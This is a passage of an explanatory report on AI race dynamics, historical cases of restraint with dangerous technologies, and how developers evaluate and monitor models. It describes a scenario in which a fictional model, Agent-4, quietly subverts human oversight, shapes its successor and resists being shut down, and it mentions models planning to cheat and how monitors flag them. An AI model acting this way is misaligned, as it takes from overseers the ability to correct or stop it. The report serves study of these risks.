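| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, extra teams add danger because the front two are likely to be closer together. The average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its own victory riskier.

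The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. Adding teams then makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With µ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

The table also shows that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is safest when teams can't tell where they stand, because they then don't know whether cutting corners would gain them anything. This finding has little practical use, since developers can't be made to forget their own capabilities. But companies and governments have some control over what they reveal to rivals. In the model, revealing capabilities adds danger when enmity is high, but can reduce it when enmity is low and capability matters little.

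Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find a more general answer by adding luck. In the original model, the higher score always wins. In theirs, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety becomes D/e again, which confirms the derivation above.

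In this model, revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning, but makes them cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Overall, revealing capabilities is safer unless the race is highly decisive. In one example with e = 0.9, rivals who know each other's capabilities run less risk than rivals who know only their own when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more risk when it is higher.

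Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he didn't show them. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. Proof of the real gap might have calmed the race. The Soviet Union did demonstrate a capability when it launched Sputnik, but the two sides were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. The cases fit the theory loosely, because the main danger of the missile race was a larger arsenal, while the model is about accidents caused by haste.

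Whether AI developers should show each other their progress therefore depends on how decisive their race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers can foresee how effort will turn into results. It is hard to tell whether AI meets that condition, given Pachocki's point that new abilities are hard to foresee.

Secrecy has another drawback, which a model with a single decision can't capture. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises newer work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A likely reason is that a firm can't respond to cheating it can't see. Armstrong and colleagues had also noted that secrecy can hinder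 trust. So hiding capabilities may calm rivals who have no agreement, but it may also undermine an agreement between rivals who want one.

A large lead isn't always safe either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and very hostile laggard may gamble on it while still behind, in which case catching up can reduce the shared risk.

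Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each team's caution protects everyone, but only partly protects against the other team's mistakes, and both teams become less careful. This is further reason to doubt the excuse that joining a race adds no danger.

### The Manhattan Trap

These models assume that winning is valuable and that the competitors are hostile to each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two things someone must believe in order to want a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first. They don't defend either assumption,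 but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

The first is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a rational China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Better security would help the United States keep its lead by making the research harder to steal, but it would also give China more reason to attack. China might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would have to be very close. In the earlier model, D would be small, and the leader could take very few safety precautions without losing its lead.

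The second reason is loss of control. If a system that could overpower every army escaped, it would be fatal to the state that built it. A decisive advantage also probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system.

Finally, the few people who controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

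Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, whereas many advocates of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. In a trust dilemma, it races only because it fears that its rival will. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that held back, but their explanation requires the reverse.)

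With these numbers, holding back makes sense even with very little trust in the rival. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever the rival did. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good it would be to win alone. Someone who expects to control the system and use it well will put that payoff above 10, while Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to put it lower.

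*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A state that treats its rival's p as fixed may be overlooking its own influence on it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Still, Katzke and Futerman show how a rational government might build superintelligence despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States could build it now and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change the decision only if it brought the 20% below 10%, which requires a way to check that China is complying.

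Katzke and Futerman think such checks could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That difference is more plausible for a secret government programme than for companies whose best commercial models also help to build their successors. They concede that AGI might benefit a country mainly by spreading through its economy, in which case being first would matter less. Their argument therefore applies best to a government that wants superintelligence as a weapon, and less well to companies competing for customers.

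### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most developers hold back, one that goes ahead may be enough to create the danger. If three developers independently reach the same dangerous gain and each is stopped with probability 0.52, as in the invented calculation earlier, the chance that all three are stopped is only 0.52³, or about 14%. Raising that chance to 52% would require stopping each developer about 80% of the time.

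The developer that goes ahead is also likely to have misjudged the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is good for the group, because it happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it.

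Suppose that releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate of the effect is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly conclude that release was beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 40% with three developers and 82% with ten, even if none of them is greedy or afraid of a rival. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winning bidder may well have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

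The number of developers therefore matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes are probably irrelevant to the most dangerous gains, which require computing power that only a few companies have. But if the method behind a gain leaks or becomes cheap to use, the other programmes become relevant too.

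Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support the principle. That objection is serious for ordinary inventions, where society can keep the successes and drop the failures, but weaker for an action whose failure nobody could reverse.

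*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a different objection, that the curse does not affect every group of agents. A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it. If two capable rivals have examined the same training method and rejected it, the developer can take that as evidence that its own estimate of the method is too optimistic. This works only if rivals tell each other what they have rejected. In a race, the developer also has a strong temptation to ignore the evidence, because using a method that everyone else has refused is a chance to get ahead.

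### Playing out the race

In role-playing exercises, people make these decisions themselves, so researchers don't have to assume that they will calculate the best move. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covered about two years. Teams chose up to two policy actions and divided their research effort without knowing what the others would do, and they could keep some moves secret. The most advanced technology in the game was roughly equivalent to AGI. When a team deployed it, a dice roll partly determined whether it was safe.

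Companies often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it in their own research. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the final technology jointly in only a "few" games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact number. When there was a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the chance to delay, but no team in any of the 43 games delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

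Players sometimes paused before they reached AGI, which often led to better results. Stopping seems to be easier when the goal is still some way off, and the 2026 training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic also came before a finished model existed. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, but that didn't guarantee a good outcome.

The government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, which gives little support to the hope that officials would step in. Some were still working on misinformation when the companies were close to AGI. Governments that took strong action early sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns, which is a problem for Barnett's expectation that rules will tighten as AI improves. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Katzke and Futerman cite this result to support their warning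 about war, so the game and their argument aren't fully independent evidence.

In at least 39 of the games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and in at least 10, such professionals were the majority. So people who know the arguments about AI risk can still end up racing when put in a competitive position, which counts against the idea that education alone would prevent it.

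But the frequencies aren't forecasts, because the designers put AGI within reach and gave teams conditions for winning. A game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish a cheat, and players who gamble and lose suffer no real harm. One stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the facilitators who judged the players' moves also designed the game and wrote up the results. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

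The Chinese government team generally took safety at least as seriously as the American one, but most players came from Europe and the United States, so their behaviour is better evidence of how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders than of what those leaders would do. The players' backgrounds are less of a problem for the finding about last-minute deployment, because it held whichever team was about to deploy. Organisers could test that finding further by changing one rule at a time, such as hiding when the game will end or giving teams a reliable way to detect cheating.

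### The committee in AI 2027

A written scenario has fewer surprises than a game because its writers decide what everyone does. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race with a model called Agent-4, which quietly begins to subvert human oversight and shape its own successor. An oversight committee votes on how to respond, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the race continues. In the other, called Slowdown, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend, and shuts it down.

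The vote is not evidence of how likely a real committee is to stop, since the writers made it go both ways. It does help identify what such a decision would depend on, including whether the evidence reaches the committee and how close the rivals are. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario meant to reflect the closer competition at the start of 2026, OpenBrain has two rivals, each only a month behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5 halves the safety that the leader can maintain, from 0.4 to 0.2.

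In the later scenario, Agent-4 also resists after the decision to stop, which the AI Futures Project considers plausible for a model that capable and that badly misaligned. In a passage quoted in *AI 202X*, the writers warn that even the original Slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how well people can align AI with their intentions, and they say they don't endorse many of the actions in it. By July 2026 the group wanted the decision to come much earlier. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it was calling for governments and companies to slow the research and delay superintelligence until 2040.

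## What have institutions done with other dangerous technologies?

Past decisions about dangerous technologies are a harder test than games of whether institutions notice a danger and permit it anyway, because people could lose their jobs or their lives over a bad decision. In five cases, from the atomic bomb to research on bird flu, some institutions went ahead, some stopped, and one promised to stop but carried on in secret. The same questions apply to each case: who saw the danger, how sure they were, who decided, what would have been lost by stopping, and what happened.

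### The Manhattan Project

In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that a bomb would not ignite the air.

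Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, calculated that the bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that his colleague Emil Konopinski had later done much better calculations. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists were relying on theory when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

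Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument a year after the test, in the secret Los Alamos report LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than the air loses it as radiation. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that favored ignition, such as supposing that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. The three physicists still admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for further work. Researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed.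 One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered.

Compton may have had an explicit limit in mind. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly below a certain figure. Horgan gives that figure as one in three million, while Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives it as three in one million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Someone could defend taking that risk to end a world war, but the people exposed to it were not consulted.

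The project's scientists noticed that ignition was a possible danger, investigated it and reached the right answer, but only insiders checked their work. Jonah Sinick, an optimist about AI whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, thought the physicists had dismissed the question without much double-checking. The 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test shows why outside checks matter. The bomb's designers assumed that one of its ingredients, lithium-7, would not react. It did, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, spreading deadly fallout. Expert calculations of this kind are wrong far more often than once in a million, so a calculation alone can't justify confidence that the chance of error is that low.

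The other decision, to keep going after the German threat had faded, is less flattering. Many scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany had decided against a full-scale project in 1942, so it wasn't racing for most of the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos in early 1944, told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that his fear looked groundless as soon as he saw how much effort the bomb demanded even from the Americans. He stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut, and asked to leave when he learned late that year that they had given up.

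Almost nobody followed Rotblat. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he says his colleagues' most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait until Japan had surrendered. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought even these troubled scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide.

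Secrecy also made a collective refusal harder. Project security did not allow Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to limit news of the German failure so that the scientists would keep working, according to a comment by Stan Norris on a post by the historian Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat may not have left purely out of conscience. Wellerstein reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that British officials pushed Rotblat out because his Polish citizenship had become a diplomatic nuisance.

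Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the project's wartime cost at $2 billion. Stopping would have meant abandoning most of that investment, along with a weapon that many expected to save American lives in Japan. Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Fear of a rival had helped start the project, but by the time that fear proved mistaken, there were other reasons to continue. This is a reason to doubt any developer who says it would stop if its competitors did.

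### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers attacked the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The senior officials who gave final permission never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

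Engineers had noticed the danger of launching Challenger in cold weather but couldn't prove it. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he couldn't put a number on the risk, and the managers could point to O-ring damage on a flight in warm weather. Nobody at the time compared the flights that had damage with those that didn't. The presidential commission on the accident later did, and found damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. Thiokol and NASA had these figures before the launch.

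Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers expected to lose a shuttle about once in 100 flights, while managers expected to lose one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th mission. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% at the engineers' rate and about 0.025% at the managers' rate. Over the whole program, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in 68.

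The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who launched the shuttle in 1986 with a known fault were following NASA's rules and believed they were being careful. She rejected the explanation that they knowingly gambled with seven lives. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings at all. When damage appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it and judged it acceptable. More damage followed, but each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people redefine a departure from the standard as normal until it becomes the new standard.

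Vaughan's account explains the years before the Challenger launch better than the final evening, when engineers had said plainly that this flight was different. Thiokol's managers knew about the objection and what might happen if it was correct. But her account does describe a common way for institutions to end up approving something they had doubts about, and the lesson is easy to forget. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling insulating foam, another fault its staff had grown used to.

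NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch several times, and another delay would have lasted a day or two. No rival would have gained anything important from it. NASA permitted a fatal danger for very little benefit, without the unusually large prize that the pessimistic argument about AGI assumes.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after a government review, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. *Elites and AI* quotes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, praising this as a model for other dangerous technologies because the country acted alone and set no conditions. According to Joy, American leaders realised that the weapons took great effort to develop but that others could easily copy them. The biologist Matthew Meselson had similarly argued to the government that cheap weapons of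 mass destruction would mostly help America's weaker enemies.

Nixon ended the American biological weapons program even though tests had shown that the weapons could work. The United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones to deter anyone, and an infection could spread back to the country that released it. Nixon gave up little by stopping and gained diplomatic credit.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The treaty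 had no inspections, so American officials could accuse the Soviet Union of cheating but couldn't prove it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after a senior scientist defected to Britain and described it.

The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals and both understood the danger of biological weapons, but only the Soviet Union kept making them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty banning the weapons had no inspections, so it could not reassure them. The United States did not resume production even when it suspected Soviet cheating, which is evidence against the claim that a country must race if its rival does. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A country that believed AGI would make that deterrent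 useless would be in a much weaker position to do the same.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. As methods for joining DNA from different species improved, more scientists began to worry. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

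The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had no evidence that anyone had come to harm, and they presented the danger as a possibility. Even so, the moratorium appears to have held. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should wait. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

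The pause delayed scientists who were competing for major discoveries, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, was soon arguing that it should end. But the delay lasted only a few months, and most of the competitors shared it. A laboratory that ignored the pause would also have found it hard to benefit, since scientists gain credit by publishing and a paper would have exposed the breach. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competitors can pause when they only suspect danger. It is weaker evidence about a long halt, since almost everyone there expected the research to continue, and about companies that keep their methods secret.

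### Making viruses more transmissible

Later biologists found it harder to agree. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an accident or a copycat could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year. Both teams had made their viruses before the pause began, and they published their papers during it.

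In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with expert review. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that officials had approved further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka without announcing it.

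Experts disagreed about the danger even more than NASA's staff had. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance of an accidental pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% a year for each laboratory doing such work. Fouchier calculated that, with his laboratory's precautions, one would happen there less than once in 33 billion years. The critics' lower figure is more than three million times his. Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, but he also wanted to continue the work, and an estimate that small has the weakness of assuming no important mistakes.

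A broader American policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it, to stop funding such dangerous experiments in countries such as China, and to suspend funding for others until a new policy was ready. The government can impose funding rules quickly because it only has to withhold money, but these rules have much less influence over laboratories that don't need the money, such as the leading AI developers. Trump also asked for a plan to cover privately funded research.

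### Technologies that people gave up

These cases became famous because something went wrong or nearly did. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, looks for quieter ones. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects technologies that someone could have expected to profit from but gave up because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for three that its researchers have studied:

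| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, accidents, political decisions |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

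AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* credits much of institutions' restraint with dangerous technologies to social norms backed by rules. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something useful. At NASA and Thiokol, by contrast, managers responsible for the schedule also judged whether it was safe to fly.

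Small groups can have a large influence early on. For decades climate scientists avoided the subject of geoengineering. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they block the experiments that could show this. Similarly, building fewer nuclear plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which made nuclear power even less attractive.

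The sums in the table probably exaggerate how tempting these technologies were. If geoengineering saved the world trillions of dollars, no single company would collect the money, and AI Impacts calls this its biggest reason for doubt. The cases still show that institutions can refuse something valuable for decades, even when the evidence of danger is weak. That doesn't mean they refuse the right things. AI Impacts considers the current rules on nuclear safety gravely mistaken, and people may have died because vaccines came later than necessary.

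### What separates restraint from permission?

| Decision | Prize | Could a rival take it? | Was the danger visible? | Who bore it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the atomic bomb despite the ignition worry | Huge | Feared, wrongly | Only in calculations | Everyone | Went ahead after checking |
| Continue without a German bomb | Huge | Not soon | Yes, to some | Japanese civilians, later everyone | Went ahead |
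| Launch Challenger | Small | No | Yes, as damage on earlier flights | The crew | Went ahead |
| Keep biological weapons (US) | Small | Yes | Yes | Anyone, including Americans | Stopped |
| Keep biological weapons (USSR) | Seemed large | Feared, wrongly | Yes | Anyone, including Soviet citizens | Continued in secret |
| Join DNA from different species | Large but slow | Yes | No | Laboratory staff, then the public | Paused, then resumed with rules |
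| Make flu more transmissible | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Everyone | Paused, resumed, restricted again |

Seven decisions are too few to separate this many causes, but they count against some simple explanations. Visible danger does not reliably produce restraint. NASA launched Challenger despite O-ring damage on earlier flights, while biologists around the world stopped experiments over a hypothetical cancer epidemic. The size of the expected benefit matters when it is very large, as it was for the atomic bomb, but Challenger went ahead for a small one. Rivalry mattered less when rivals could see one another's work, as biologists could in 1974 and the superpowers could not.

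People also seem more willing to accept a danger that falls on someone else. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first and would die with them. By contrast, the managers who approved the Challenger launch would not be on board, and the crew never heard about the engineers' objection. But sharing the danger does not guarantee caution, since Soviet scientists worked with anthrax near their own homes.

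Who had the burden of proof fits the cases better than any column in the table. Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. On the evening before the Challenger launch, its engineers felt that they had to prove the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. In 1974 the biologists instead required safety to be shown first, and waited until they had agreed on precautions. Ethics boards do the same with medical trials. When the evidence is ambiguous, whoever has to prove their case usually loses, so a rule about the burden of proof can decide the outcome in advance.

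### How far does the comparison with AGI hold?

A list of famous cases may make permission look more common than it is, because people remember disasters better than quiet restraint. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the bomb as one of the most famous and well-studied examples of a transformative technology. People write few books about weapons that governments considered and dropped. AI Impacts lists eleven plausible cases of restraint that it hasn't investigated, including the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

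Other biases can make institutions look more cautious than they were. Some apparent restraint is secrecy. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, for example, an outside observer might have counted the Soviet biological weapons programme as a success for arms control. Risks that end well also attract less attention than those that end badly. And a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it, so the world's survival so far is weaker evidence of past caution than it seems.

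The other objection is that AGI may offer more than any of these technologies did. Most decisions to stop involved technologies whose benefits were small, slow to arrive or hard for one party to keep. AI Impacts expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering. If it is right, the closest precedent is the atomic bomb, whose builders expected a huge benefit, feared a rival and continued even after the rival had dropped out. But AGI may also threaten its makers more directly than the bomb did, and the physicists working on the bomb did investigate the one outcome that would have killed them too.

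Even with the same level of restraint, AI may also be harder to control. An inspector can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that trains an AI model from one that updates a search engine. The harm from most earlier technologies grew with the amount in use, so a norm that prevented nine out of ten nuclear plants would prevent roughly nine tenths of the harm. But a single AI system might cause a global disaster, so a norm that stopped nine out of ten developers might prevent very little of the harm.

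## Would a developer notice the danger in its own model?

Unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, AI developers often can't say in advance what they fear, because nobody writes a model's abilities into it line by line. In Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, compares making a model to growing something. A developer finds out what a model can do by giving it tasks and watching what it does.

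### Where a developer looks

Staff can run evaluations on early versions of a model during training and on the finished model. One of the best-known evaluations comes from METR, an independent research organisation. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take, then has a model attempt each task six times. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

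The developer then compares its findings with the capability thresholds in its safety framework. OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for cybersecurity and a Critical one above it. A model that reaches Critical needs extra safeguards even if only OpenAI's staff use it.

The chain of thought can reveal a problem that no evaluation was designed to find, such as a plan to cheat. Models produce far more of it than people can read, so developers have other models read it and flag anything suspicious.

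Developers can also monitor a model while it works inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra in September, reports that OpenAI monitors every internal use in which Astra can operate software tools. The most urgent alarms page someone who can stop the work.

A monitor can raise so many alarms that a developer has a complete record of a dangerous act but doesn't know about it, because nobody has reviewed that record yet. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and simulated how Astra would have handled the last step of each. The monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged lesser problems in 13.6%. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags and 136,000 lesser ones. *Top AI companies probing tens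 of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through a backlog on that scale.

### When the tests run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. If it passes nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to guess it by extrapolating. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours could get almost the same score.

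METR (2026) wrote in January that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models, and that it was trying to raise the upper limit of what it could measure. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Harder tests are slow to make because someone has to find out how long the tasks take people. A single attempt at each of fifty tasks that take a professional a month would require more than four years of skilled work. Running a model through METR's existing tasks takes at least one or two weeks, and METR warns that its list doesn't include every capable model.

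OpenAI's Astra also reached the ceiling of a test, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test too.

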